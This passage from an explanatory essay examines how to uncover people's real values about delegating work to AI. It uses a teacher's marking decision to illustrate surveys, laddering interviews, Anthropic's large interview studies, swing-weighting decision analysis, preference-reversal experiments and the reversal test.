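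Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves. Their figures support this less clearly than it seems. At first the public withheld support for automating 70 per cent of occupations. With better and cheaper AI, support extended to two-fifths of these, or 28 per cent of all occupations, leaving 42 per cent without support. If the 12 per cent that people found repugnant all belong to this group, neither performance nor repugnance explains the remaining 30 per cent. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a university newsletter's article on the study, mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs where technical progress was not enough to gain support. In many of these cases, resistance may have weakened without turning into support. Or people may have had mixed reasons, such as liking their baker and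 worrying about whether she could pay her rent.

Some objections that seem to be about principle may also be about performance. It is easy to imagine AI that files documents better than a clerk, but much harder to imagine AI that does better than a priest at a deathbed, because being a person may be part of what makes the priest good at it. A respondent may therefore reject such an AI because she doesn't believe it could be that good, rather than because she would refuse it if it were.

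The public's answers were also about replacing people altogether. According to SUFE, 94 per cent of respondents favoured using present-day AI to help people do their jobs. Similarly, Wheeler's respondents least wanted automation in mental health, but when those open to some AI described how it should help with coping strategies, 90 per cent of their answers asked for support or collaboration.

### Whose answers they are

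Different groups gave similar answers about emotional support and creative work. Emotional support ranked last among the activities AI users would hand over, and the public put therapists among the occupations it most wanted to protect. Creative work ranked second to last among AI users, workers in arts and media were reluctant to automate it, and the public objected strongly to replacing artists. Because these groups answered different questions in separate surveys, their agreement is better evidence than any single ranking.

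For other tasks, the answer may depend on who is asked. Ticket agents put tracing lost baggage at the bottom of their list of tasks to automate. Wheeler's respondents most wanted automation in travel, where one of the five situations was following up on a lost bag. Wheeler doesn't report that situation separately, so it is plausible but not certain that agents and passengers disagree. Agents may enjoy solving the problem and calming an upset customer, or worry about their jobs, while the customer just wants the suitcase. A company that asked only its staff would keep the task human, but it might automate the task if it asked only its passengers.

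Neither workers nor the people they serve have an automatic right to decide. Workers know what the work involves and may lose their income or the part of the job they like. The people they serve have to live with the result, and sometimes the human contact matters more to them than to the worker. Most teachers at Ana's school might say in a survey that they would gladly hand over marking, but the school would also have to ask the pupils, because some may want their essays read by someone they can argue with.

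Members of the public have less at stake when they judge other people's jobs. Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own occupations, and Riley warns in the SUFE article that hypothetical answers are easy to give and that people may be less comfortable once automation starts happening. Respondents also may not have considered which workers their judgements would protect. According to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, the occupations that the public would shield tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate number of White workers and of women. If governments protected jobs according to public feeling, many badly paid workers would get no protection, however much they valued their work. A strong public reaction is therefore a reason to look closely at an occupation, but it doesn't settle whether its workers deserve more protection than others.

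### Deep values and gut reactions

Friis and Riley treat an objection to AI as a matter of principle if it persists even when AI performs better. Psychologists who study moral conviction are more suspicious of such objections. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did indicated that they would not change their view even if it proved beneficial. An earlier abstract reports this disregard for risks and benefits in three of the four uses, AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

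Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suspect that the feeling comes first and the reasons later. Their main evidence is that attitudes to the different uses were so closely correlated that a single tendency to moralise AI explained them best. This would be odd if people had weighed each use on its merits, because the risks of a computer-generated picture have little in common with those of bad legal advice. According to a blunter passage in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), "You're watching someone feel" when a person gives one reason after another for opposing AI and each fails under mild scrutiny.

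The same passage gives some evidence that people act on these convictions. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five in six others do) predicted 42 per cent less actual use of AI. The conviction came up to 573 days before the behaviour, which makes it less likely that people who had no use for AI invented a principle afterwards. Something else, such as a general dislike of technology companies, could still explain both the conviction and the lower use.

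None of this shows that unyielding opposition is only a gut reaction. Most people would refuse to read a partner's diary, and few would change their minds if they heard that people who did so had happier relationships, but we don't usually conclude that they haven't thought about it. If an activity has final value, a person who cares about that value should be unmoved when a machine gets better results, because she wasn't doing it for the results. The single tendency behind people's attitudes doesn't settle the question either, since it could be a vague unease about machines or a general conviction that some things should come from other people, which would apply to pictures and companions alike.

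In a guest essay on a fellow psychologist's newsletter, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a principled rejection of AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things. This is a fair challenge, because a person can reach a coherent position through disgust or by copying her friends. But the origin of a belief doesn't prove it false. Someone who first felt uneasy about AI companions may later find good reasons for the unease, or may find that she has none.

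A better test is whether anything could change the person's mind. Ana thinks she should write the condolence letter to her widowed friend herself, and no improvement in the system's prose would persuade her otherwise. On a questionnaire that mentioned only benefits, she would look like someone who had stopped thinking. But suppose her friend told her that she had received forty letters, had been too tired to read most of them, and would really like someone to come round and cook. If Ana went to cook instead of writing, that would show that she cared about giving her friend real attention, with the letter as one way of doing so, and that her objection was not a blind reaction to machines.

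## How interviews and weighting turn wishes into values

Interviewing techniques help find the reason behind a person's first answer, such as Ana's refusal to delegate the condolence letter, and decision analysis helps compare those reasons when they conflict. Ana needs both to decide about her marking, because she wants to be rid of the pile but would miss having read and judged the work.

### Asking why until the answers stop

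Market researchers use a technique called laddering. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes it as a one-to-one interview built around the question "Why is that important to you?" The interviewer asks this about the first answer, then about each later answer, until the person has no further reason to give. The technique rests on Jonathan Gutman's 1982 means-end theory, according to which people choose products for their attributes, want the attributes for their consequences, and care about the consequences because of their personal values.

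One woman in a study of salty snacks preferred flavoured chips. They had a strong taste, so she ate fewer of them. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure, and her figure mattered to her self-esteem. An interviewer who stopped at her first answer would not have learned that her preference was connected to her self-esteem.

Ana's ladder might start with her wish that AI would mark the essays. Asked why that matters, she says she wouldn't have a pile waiting for her every evening. That matters because she hurries the bedtime story to get back to the pile, and bedtime matters because her child uses that half hour to tell her about the day. If someone asks why she wants to hear about the day, she has nothing to add, because she wants it for its own sake. She has moved from something with instrumental value to something with final value. She can also see other ways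 to protect bedtime, such as marking at lunchtime or persuading the school to set fewer essays.

People often can't say why something matters to them. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen without it, or asking about a particular occasion. When they asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, people named obvious differences, such as hamburgers versus chicken, which didn't help explain what mattered to them. Asking them to picture a real situation helped, such as a mother stopping for lunch with her children on the way home from the shops. Ana may find it easier to explain what was wrong with last Tuesday evening than to say what she values about evenings.

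The method has two weaknesses. A polite person who hears "why?" five times will probably supply five reasons, and may make up some of them on the spot. The answer at the top of the ladder can also be too general to show which activities to keep. "Time with my child" is an equally good reason to hand over the marking and to keep the bedtime story, so Ana needs the answers on the lower rungs to see which activity gets in the way of what.

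### Eighty thousand interviews

A much larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), used similar follow-up questions. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages. It asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then asked about the hope behind the wish.

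Many people who began by asking for productivity went on to describe a different wish. A wish to automate e-mail, for example, became a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had made it possible, one Tuesday, "to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". The final analysis put 11.1 per cent of respondents in a category called "time freedom", which covers family, friends, hobbies and rest. But the largest group, 18.8 per cent, wanted to do better or more meaningful work, so people who ask for productivity don't always want something else. Anthropic does not report how many people changed their answer, and some of the 11.1 per cent may have talked about family from the start.

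Claude also sorted the answers, assigning each person one main wish. Someone who wanted both better work and more time at home was counted under only one of these. Anthropic says Claude drafts the interview guide too, though researchers revise it and check the analysis. If Claude tends to interpret complaints about e-mail as wishes for family time, that tendency could have affected the questions, the conversations and the coding.

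The respondents were also active users of the company's product who had chosen to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a companion paper, warns that Claude inferred many details about them, such as occupation, and that the findings need to be confirmed by structured surveys. Regular users can differ a good deal from other people. In a separate Anthropic survey, 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who never used it at work. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how common each wish is among the public, but better evidence that a follow-up question can bring out a different wish from the one first stated.

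One participant published a full transcript in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. They first said they wanted AI to do research, organising and planning for side projects. The interviewer asked what that would free them to do, and then why it mattered. Their answers showed that they wanted to be like an orchestra conductor, in charge of the result and careful about how it was made. Someone who had heard only the first answer might have offered a system that did the whole project, which the participant later said would be frightening.

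The interviewer called the conductor comparison "a powerful image" and later described control as central to the participant's vision. Reynolds and Gutman tell interviewers to avoid even non-verbal signs of approval, because people respond to them. Three months later the participant still wanted to be the conductor, which is some evidence that the praise did not create the wish.

An interview can uncover a sincere wish without correcting a mistaken belief about how to fulfil it. Half of Anthropic's respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, but nearly a fifth mentioned losing time to it or getting busier. A freelance software engineer in France said that the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all". In the Anthropic companion paper, 10 per cent of those who named a beneficiary of their higher productivity said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting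 it. Ana should therefore check whether handing her marking to AI would give her unhurried bedtimes. If the school responds by giving her a fourth class, she will have given up the marking and still have to hurry the bedtime story.

### The objectives people forget

Laddering starts from whatever a person happens to mention. In 1992 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued for "value-focused thinking", in which people work out what they want from a decision before they compare the options. Otherwise they tend to consider only how the available options differ.

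Keeney and others distinguish fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which help to achieve them. Learning more is a means objective for someone who studies only to get a pay rise, but a fundamental one for someone who enjoys knowing things. People should judge options by the fundamental objectives and use the means objectives to think up new options. A fundamental objective need not have final value. Good feedback is a fundamental objective in Ana's decision about marking, even though it is worth having mainly because pupils learn from it. If she chose a much broader objective, such as "my pupils do well in life", she could hardly tell the options apart.

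Listing your objectives is harder than it sounds. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about thirty, and marked which of these they had already written down. Two groups considered their past choice of business school, and a third considered the summer internship they were then choosing.

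| Average number of objectives | Business school, first group (62 people) | Business school, second group (70 people) | Internship (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each group, the students had missed more than half of the objectives they ticked, and many of these were important. In the second group, which ranked its objectives about a week later, 35 per cent of the students had left out the objective they ranked first. Lack of time can't explain the result, because the internship group had a week to think and got a reminder halfway through.

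Some students, though, may have ticked plausible items on the list that they had never cared about. To check that they were paying attention, Bond and colleagues asked the internship group to rate the importance of their objectives from 1 to 9 and included a decoy, mentoring other employees. The decoy averaged 2.9, while the objectives students had forgotten averaged 6.8 and those they had remembered 7.4, so the students did not rate everything highly. But the decoy appeared only at the rating stage, so it can't show how many items students had ticked on the master list without caring about them.

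Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways to help people list their objectives. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that they had missed important ones. Other aids, including sample objectives, helped less. According to Bond and colleagues, people miss objectives because they consider too narrow a range and don't think hard enough about the objectives within it.

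Ana could begin with feedback quality and free evenings, assume she has forgotten something, and consider each person involved. Thinking about her pupils and their parents might remind her that she gets to know pupils through their essays and has to be able to explain a grade to parents. She should also look for duplicates, because listing both "less time spent marking" and "free evenings" would count the same benefit twice.

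### Weighing Ana's marking

Suppose Ana settles on three objectives: the quality of the feedback, free evenings and knowing her pupils. She could mark everything herself, have AI draft the marks and comments for her to check, or leave it all to AI. No option is best on every objective, so she has to decide how much each one counts. Decision analysts often do this with a method called swing weighting.

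Ana starts by imagining every objective at the worst level that any of the three arrangements would produce. The feedback is as poor as AI would give alone, she has no free evenings, and she knows her pupils only by their grades. If she could raise just one objective from its worst level to its best, she would choose feedback, so she gives that swing 100 points. She judges the other two swings against it, giving 80 points to free evenings and 60 to knowing her pupils.

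To get the weights, she divides each number by the sum of all three, which is 240. Next she scores each arrangement on each objective, from 0 for the worst of the three to 100 for the best. She gives her own feedback only 50, because her comments get thin by the fortieth essay. The total for an arrangement is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where each w is a weight and each v is the arrangement's score on that objective.

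| Arrangement | Feedback quality (weight 0.417) | Free evenings (0.333) | Knowing pupils (0.250) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana marks everything | 50 | 0 | 100 | 45.8 |
| AI drafts, Ana checks | 100 | 60 | 40 | 71.7 |
| AI alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |

Having AI draft the marks wins easily. But suppose that a week later Ana reads an essay about a holiday and realises that the pupil's parents have separated. She decides that she has badly underrated what she learns from reading, and raises the weight of knowing her pupils from 60 points to 200. Marking everything herself now leads by 65.8 to 60.0. The AI system and her job are the same, and the result changed only because she revised one weight, which she set by asking herself how much she cared.

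She doesn't need to know that number exactly. The two leading arrangements tie when knowing her pupils gets about 163 points, so it makes no difference whether the right figure is 60 or 120. She only has to decide whether getting to know her pupils through their essays matters at least 1.6 times as much to her as the improvement in feedback. She can check the other weights in the same way. Even if free evenings got no points, AI drafting would still beat marking everything herself, by 77.5 to 68.8. On these figures, the better feedback is enough to justify giving up marking, though she may have thought she was doing it because she was tired.

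Ana has to weigh the swings, meaning the gaps between the worst and best options on each objective, rather than the objectives in general. If someone asked her how important feedback was, she would say "very", whatever the options. But if next year's AI system commented almost as well alone as with her checking, the gap between the worst and best feedback would be smaller, and that swing should get fewer points, even though she cares about feedback as much as ever. Because AI systems are improving quickly, weights that Ana set a year ago could mislead her.

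### When the rate of exchange changes

Adding the scores this way makes sense only if Ana's values trade off at a constant rate. Suppose 100 points for free evenings means all five school nights are free, so each is worth 20. With her original weights, one free evening makes up for losing about 27 points on knowing her pupils. That rate has to be the same for her first free evening and her fifth, and whether she knows her pupils well or hardly at all.

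She can test this by asking how much of what she knows about her pupils she would give up for one free evening if she had none, and how much for a fifth if she already had four. She would probably give up more for the first, which would be a great relief, than for the fifth, which she might spend watching television.

This problem is easy to fix, because the scores don't have to rise in equal steps. If three free evenings give her most of the benefit of five, she can score them at 80 instead of 60, which raises the total for AI drafting to 78.3.

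Objectives that affect each other are harder to deal with. A comment on a muddled paragraph may help much more if it comes from someone who remembers the pupil getting confused in class. The value of good feedback then depends on how well Ana knows the pupil, which separate scores for the two won't reflect. She could combine them into one objective, such as "comments that fit the pupil", or compare each arrangement as a whole.

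Ana may also refuse some trade-offs. If she gave free evenings 400 points and left the other two objectives at 100 and 60, AI alone would score 71.4 and AI drafting 65.0. She might reply that no number of free evenings would justify giving pupils grades for work that nobody had read. Decision analysts call the weighted sum a compensatory rule, because a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another. Ana can add a non-compensatory rule by setting a minimum, such as that a person must read every essay that counts towards a final grade. She would then rule out any arrangement that falls short before weighing the rest. It may be impossible to rank some values against each other, whatever weights she chooses.

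A minimum is easy to state, so she should compare hers with what she already does. If she skims the last ten essays when she is exhausted, she is already giving up knowledge of her pupils to get more sleep. Either her real minimum is lower than she thought, or she has been falling below it and AI drafting might help her meet it.

### What trials with patients found

The best evidence on whether such exercises help comes from medicine. Patients choosing between treatments can use decision aids, such as leaflets and websites, that explain the options. Some include exercises to clarify patients' values, such as rating possible outcomes or dividing points among them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises.

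The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their own stated values, but only by 4 percentage points in the 11 trials that measured this. In 14 trials, they also reduced decisional conflict (roughly, feeling torn and uncertain) by a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as small. Multicriteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes swing weighting, was the most effective at bringing choices into line with values.

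Other trials found mixed effects or none. In several trials on cancer screening, the exercises changed which feature of a test people called most important but not whether they intended to have the test. Three trials found less regret about the decision, and two found no difference. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, open discussion improved communication about their future care but increased their distress, and it did not change decisional conflict or well-being. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* that an exercise brought choices closer to people's values without making them feel clearer or less conflicted.

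The evidence that multicriteria decision analysis works may be partly circular, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. The method shows people which option best fits the values they have just stated, and the trials count it as a success if they choose that option. People making imaginary decisions also strongly influenced the main results. The exercises may therefore do more to make people's choices match their stated values than to help them state those values accurately.

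Many of these exercises use a fixed list of objectives, and people may not be able to add their own. Suppose Ana's worksheet had listed only feedback and free evenings. With the same points and scores, AI drafting would have come first with 82.2, followed by AI alone with 44.4 and marking everything herself with 27.8. If she had then chosen AI drafting, researchers running a trial would have counted her choice as fitting her values, even if knowing her pupils mattered more to her than anything on the worksheet.

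## Why stated preferences are unreliable guides

Ana's worksheet gave a clear answer about her marking, but the answer depended on which objectives it listed. She may not have had any preference about AI and marking before she filled it in. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this problem in his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" He contrasted two views. In one, people have a ready answer to any question about their values, so a researcher only has to word the question clearly. In the other, people have only some basic values and must use them to work out answers to unfamiliar questions. Fischhoff also allowed for positions in between.

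Ana knows without thinking whether she prefers tea or coffee, but she has no ready answer about letting AI draft her pupils' marks, because until recently nobody could have offered her that. She has to build an answer from things she cares about, such as fairness to her pupils and time with her child. The result is a constructed preference, one she forms while answering the question, so how the question is asked influences it.

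### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from a gambling experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a smaller chance of a big prize. The students picked the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Someone who prefers one bet should put a higher price on it, but 127 students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

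The researchers then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players used their own money. This is one of the pairs.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | 9 chips won |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | 9 chips won |

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports that players chose these two bets about equally often, yet 87 per cent of those who chose the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same reversal in 185 of the 229 cases where a player chose the safer of two favourable bets. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because the opposite reversal was rare. When players chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher in only 25 of 255 cases.

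Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. To set a price in chips, they start from the prize, which is also in chips, and don't lower it enough to account for the risk. When they choose, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. The inconsistency can cost them money. Suppose a player values the riskier bet at 20 chips and the safer one at 10, but would rather play the safer one. A dealer could sell her the riskier bet for 20, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for 10, leaving her 10 chips poorer without having played either bet.

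In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make preference reversals disappear by testing rival explanations, including the possibility that people behave differently when psychologists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Slovic reports that later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ana's weekly marking gives her some repetition and feedback, so her preferences about it may become more consistent. But she will probably write few condolence letters, and she is unlikely to get frank feedback on them.

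Reversals also occur outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people preferred cleaner air to a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. People look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air seem nobler, while a computer makes them think of prices. Surveys about AI could have a similar problem. Wheeler's respondents ranked travel above work when they said how much they would hand to AI, but below it when they named a price, though this may be only because the work tasks were bigger.

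### Whether people know what they enjoy

If Ana wants to hand over her marking because she doesn't enjoy it, she has reason to check that impression first. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers for a week, asking them at random moments what they were doing and how it felt. Most moments of "flow", a state of absorption in something that is demanding but within one's abilities, came at work. Yet the workers were more motivated in their leisure time, and at work they more often wished they were doing something else.

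Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge what they want by the social convention that work is a burden, rather than by how they actually feel. If so, workers who tell surveys they want a task automated may be giving up some of their best hours. But Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre counted a moment as flow whenever a person reported unusually high challenge and skill, without measuring absorption directly, and it's hardly paradoxical to want a rest from challenges.

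In *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, Engeser and Baumann (2014) repeated the study with a direct measure. They contacted 100 employees seven times a day for a week and also asked about happiness and tension. These are some of the average scores, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
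| Creative activities (part of active leisure) | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Passive leisure, such as television | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Social duties, including childcare | 4.76 | 4.75 | 3.40 |

Work produced more flow than leisure, though only slightly more than active leisure. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* reports the same general pattern, with schoolteachers as an example. But people were also less happy and more tense at work, which is reason enough to want to be elsewhere. *Are you happy while you work?* finds an even larger disadvantage in happiness. Of the 40 activities it compares, only being ill in bed ranked below paid work.

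The workers who wanted to be somewhere else may therefore have known their own feelings well. But "enjoy" can refer to absorption, happiness or relief from tension, and an activity may bring one but not another. When asked in a survey whether she enjoys marking, Ana may say no because it makes her tense, even though it also absorbs her. She would learn more from noting all three feelings at random moments during a week of marking than from giving a single general answer.

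But she shouldn't let the notes decide for her. Creative activities, such as making music, had the highest flow scores in the table, so her cello would probably do well. Bedtime reading might do badly, because childcare is in the category with the most tension and one of the lowest happiness scores. That category also includes doing work for other people and is based on only 72 reports, but the result is easy to believe. A parent can be tired and irritable while reading a story and still be right to think that those evenings matter more than most of what she enjoys.

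### What effort does to judgement

People also tend to overvalue what they have made themselves, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called the "IKEA effect" in 2012. In one of their experiments, people who assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while people who received the same box ready-made bid 48 cents. In another, amateurs who folded paper frogs and cranes would pay about 23 cents for their own work, while other people would pay only 5 cents for it. Those other people offered 27 cents for an expert's version, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as others valued an expert's.

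A high bid isn't a mistake in itself, because a crooked paper frog may be worth more to the person who folded it, just as Ana's playing is worth more to her than a better recording. But the folders also wrongly expected other people to share their opinion.

Ana could easily confuse two reasons for writing her own comments on essays. She wants to have read and judged the work herself, and the experiments give her no reason to doubt that. She may also think her comments are more useful than the system's, but the effort she puts into them may bias her in their favour, so she should ask a colleague to compare some of each without knowing who wrote them. The same bias could favour AI. If she spends an hour getting the system to produce a good letter, she may think better of it than the widow will.

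The stakes in these experiments were a few cents, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about how far a teacher misjudges her work. Norton and his colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were making or took it apart. This suggests that people value the completed work, not merely the effort. If Ana starts every comment and the system finishes it, she might therefore do much of the work but get little satisfaction from it.

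### Looking at the choice from the other side

People may want to keep an activity simply because they are used to it, and they may refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine for the same reason. In his 1974 version, the user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

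Felipe De Brigard pointed out that anyone who plugs into the experience machine also leaves behind the life they know. In a 2010 study, he reversed the choice. Students imagined learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake, and could now return to their real lives. When they were told nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed, and if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

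If people cared about reality above everything else, far more of them would have chosen to leave. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it. Just over half of those who knew nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everyone and everything familiar to return to those lives, which is hard to explain unless they gave reality some weight.

Ana can test whether she keeps bedtime reading out of habit by imagining that an AI had read to her child every night since birth and that someone now offered her the half hour. If she would gladly take it, habit isn't why she keeps bedtime reading. If she would say that the AI's reading works perfectly well, habit may explain much of her current preference.

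In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more systematic check, the reversal test, for anything that can go up or down. People who think a change in one direction would be bad should also consider a change in the other direction. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one, or at least why moving away from it isn't worthwhile. If they can't, they may simply be favouring what they already have.

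To apply the test to her marking, Ana needs a quantity she can both raise and lower. The amount of marking done by AI is currently zero, so she can't lower it. She could instead use the number of sets of essays she reads herself, say six a term. She thinks letting AI mark three of them would be bad, because she would know her pupils less well. If reading more would help her know them better, she also needs a reason not to set nine, and she says nine would exhaust her. A head of department who retired years ago picked six, so she still has to explain why it is the right number.

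She may have a good explanation. Perhaps she has tried other numbers and settled on six, or switching to AI would bring work and risks that outweigh a small gain. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of a change can justify leaving things alone. The test also doesn't address some of her reasons. If she believes that every pupil is owed a human reader, she objects to AI marking any set, whether or not six is the best number.

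Bostrom and Ord add a second step, the double reversal test. Suppose Ana takes over a sick colleague's classes, and her marking rises from six sets of essays to twelve. She lets AI mark six sets and reads the other six herself. When the colleague returns, the total falls back to six. Should Ana read all six herself again, or let AI keep marking half and read only three? If she would keep using AI, she has a strong reason to let it mark half her essays now, before any colleague falls ill. But she would have to be sure she was judging by what she cares about today, since months of AI marking might change that.

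### What people say they do with AI

People who want to keep control of a task may also be wrong about how much control they have. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals how they used AI. Of these, 65 per cent said its main role was augmentation, meaning that it worked with them on a task, and 35 per cent described automation, where AI does the task directly. But in Anthropic's records of how people used Claude, 47 per cent of cases were augmentation and 49 per cent were automation.

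People may overstate how much they contribute when they work with AI. They have a motive, since 69 per cent of the general group mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept the process secret from colleagues. Anthropic lists this kind of misreporting as one possible explanation for the difference between the interviews and the usage records, but it also offers several innocent ones. The interviews and the records covered different people. Some professionals may use Claude for one sort of task and another company's AI for the rest. A conversation can also look like automation when the user rewrites the result somewhere else, as Ana would if she copied a draft letter into her own document and changed half of it.

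The two figures are also hard to compare because 65 per cent is a share of people and 47 per cent is a share of tasks. Suppose two people each have five conversations in which they work with the AI, and a third person has ten in which they hand over the task completely. Two-thirds of these people mainly use AI for augmentation, but only half of the conversations involve it, even if all three people describe their use truthfully. Checking whether people misdescribe their use would require comparing each person's account with their own records.

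The interviews with creative workers are more revealing because they show conflicts within individual accounts. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions, though Anthropic doesn't give a count. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. The participants knew that an AI system was interviewing them, which may have affected what they said, but people seldom invent facts that embarrass them.

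These artists described their work accurately once the conversation reached the details. A survey that asked only whether they wanted control would have recorded a yes and missed how often they gave it up. It's unclear whether they value control less than they claim, or value it greatly but lose it bit by bit because accepting the next suggestion is always easier than replacing it. Some artists also said they needed AI to keep up with the market, so what they do is an imperfect guide to what they want. Ana could save a few of the system's drafts and compare them with the comments she sends. If she changes only one word in fifty, she'll know she has given up more of the marking than she meant to.

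### Building a preference well

Even if people build their preferences as they answer, some answers are sounder than others. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, mention complaints about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature, for instance that they leave out important information. As Slovic reports it, they proposed that researchers work less like archaeologists uncovering a hidden value and more like architects, helping people build an answer they can defend.

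In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade developed this idea into a "building code" for preferences. They judged an answer by how a person had reached it, since there may be no earlier answer to compare it with. Broadly, a person should consider a wide range of options and objectives, face the trade-offs between them and use the relevant information. Researchers should ask in more than one way and check that the answers change when relevant factors change, but not when irrelevant ones do.

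A survey on delegation could easily adopt several of these rules. Before asking how much of a task people want to hand over, it could describe a range of arrangements, such as AI drafting for a person to check. It could also list possible objectives, since people forget many of their own. It could ask half the respondents to imagine that they do the task now, and the other half to imagine that AI has always done it for them. If their answers differed greatly, the researchers would know how much of the resistance came from habit.

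Checking whether answers change only when they should is just as easy. Ana's answer should probably change if the pile grows from thirty essays to ninety, but not if the interviewer asks about marking before the cello instead of after it. Shao's team asked workers about enjoyment and job loss first, which encouraged them to consider more than convenience but may also have made them focus on their fears. Asking a random half of the workers the questions in the opposite order would have shown whether the order mattered.

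Making people face trade-offs is riskier, because it can change their answer as well as clarify it. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, in which 67 per cent of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Asking teachers how many free hours would make up for reading one fewer set of essays may likewise make them care more about hours than they otherwise would. Asking them only for a straight choice may make them care less about hours, because duty to pupils sounds like a better reason than tiredness.

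A good survey would therefore ask both ways, show people any conflict between their answers and let them revise. Urging them to be careful isn't enough. In the last of their 1971 experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payouts, repeated each question three times and reminded the 14 participants of their earlier answers to it. When participants chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56 per cent of the time. But they were reminded of their choices and prices separately, and never saw the two side by side.

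The person who designs the questions strongly influences the result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, saw this problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options also helps form the patient's preference and must try not to dominate it. A company that sells marking software would have an interest in asking teachers about their free evenings first. A school could let teachers and pupils help write the questions, and publish the wording along with the answers. Some people will still give conflicting answers after seeing the conflict and thinking it over. The school should report them as undecided, because an average would hide their indecision.

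## Reflective equilibrium applied to delegation

A person who learns that two of her answers conflict still has to decide which one to change. The best-known way to decide is reflective equilibrium, in which she revises whichever judgement or principle she is less willing to keep, until they all fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is dominant in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who never mention it are probably using it when they test a principle against an example.

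### From logic to ethics

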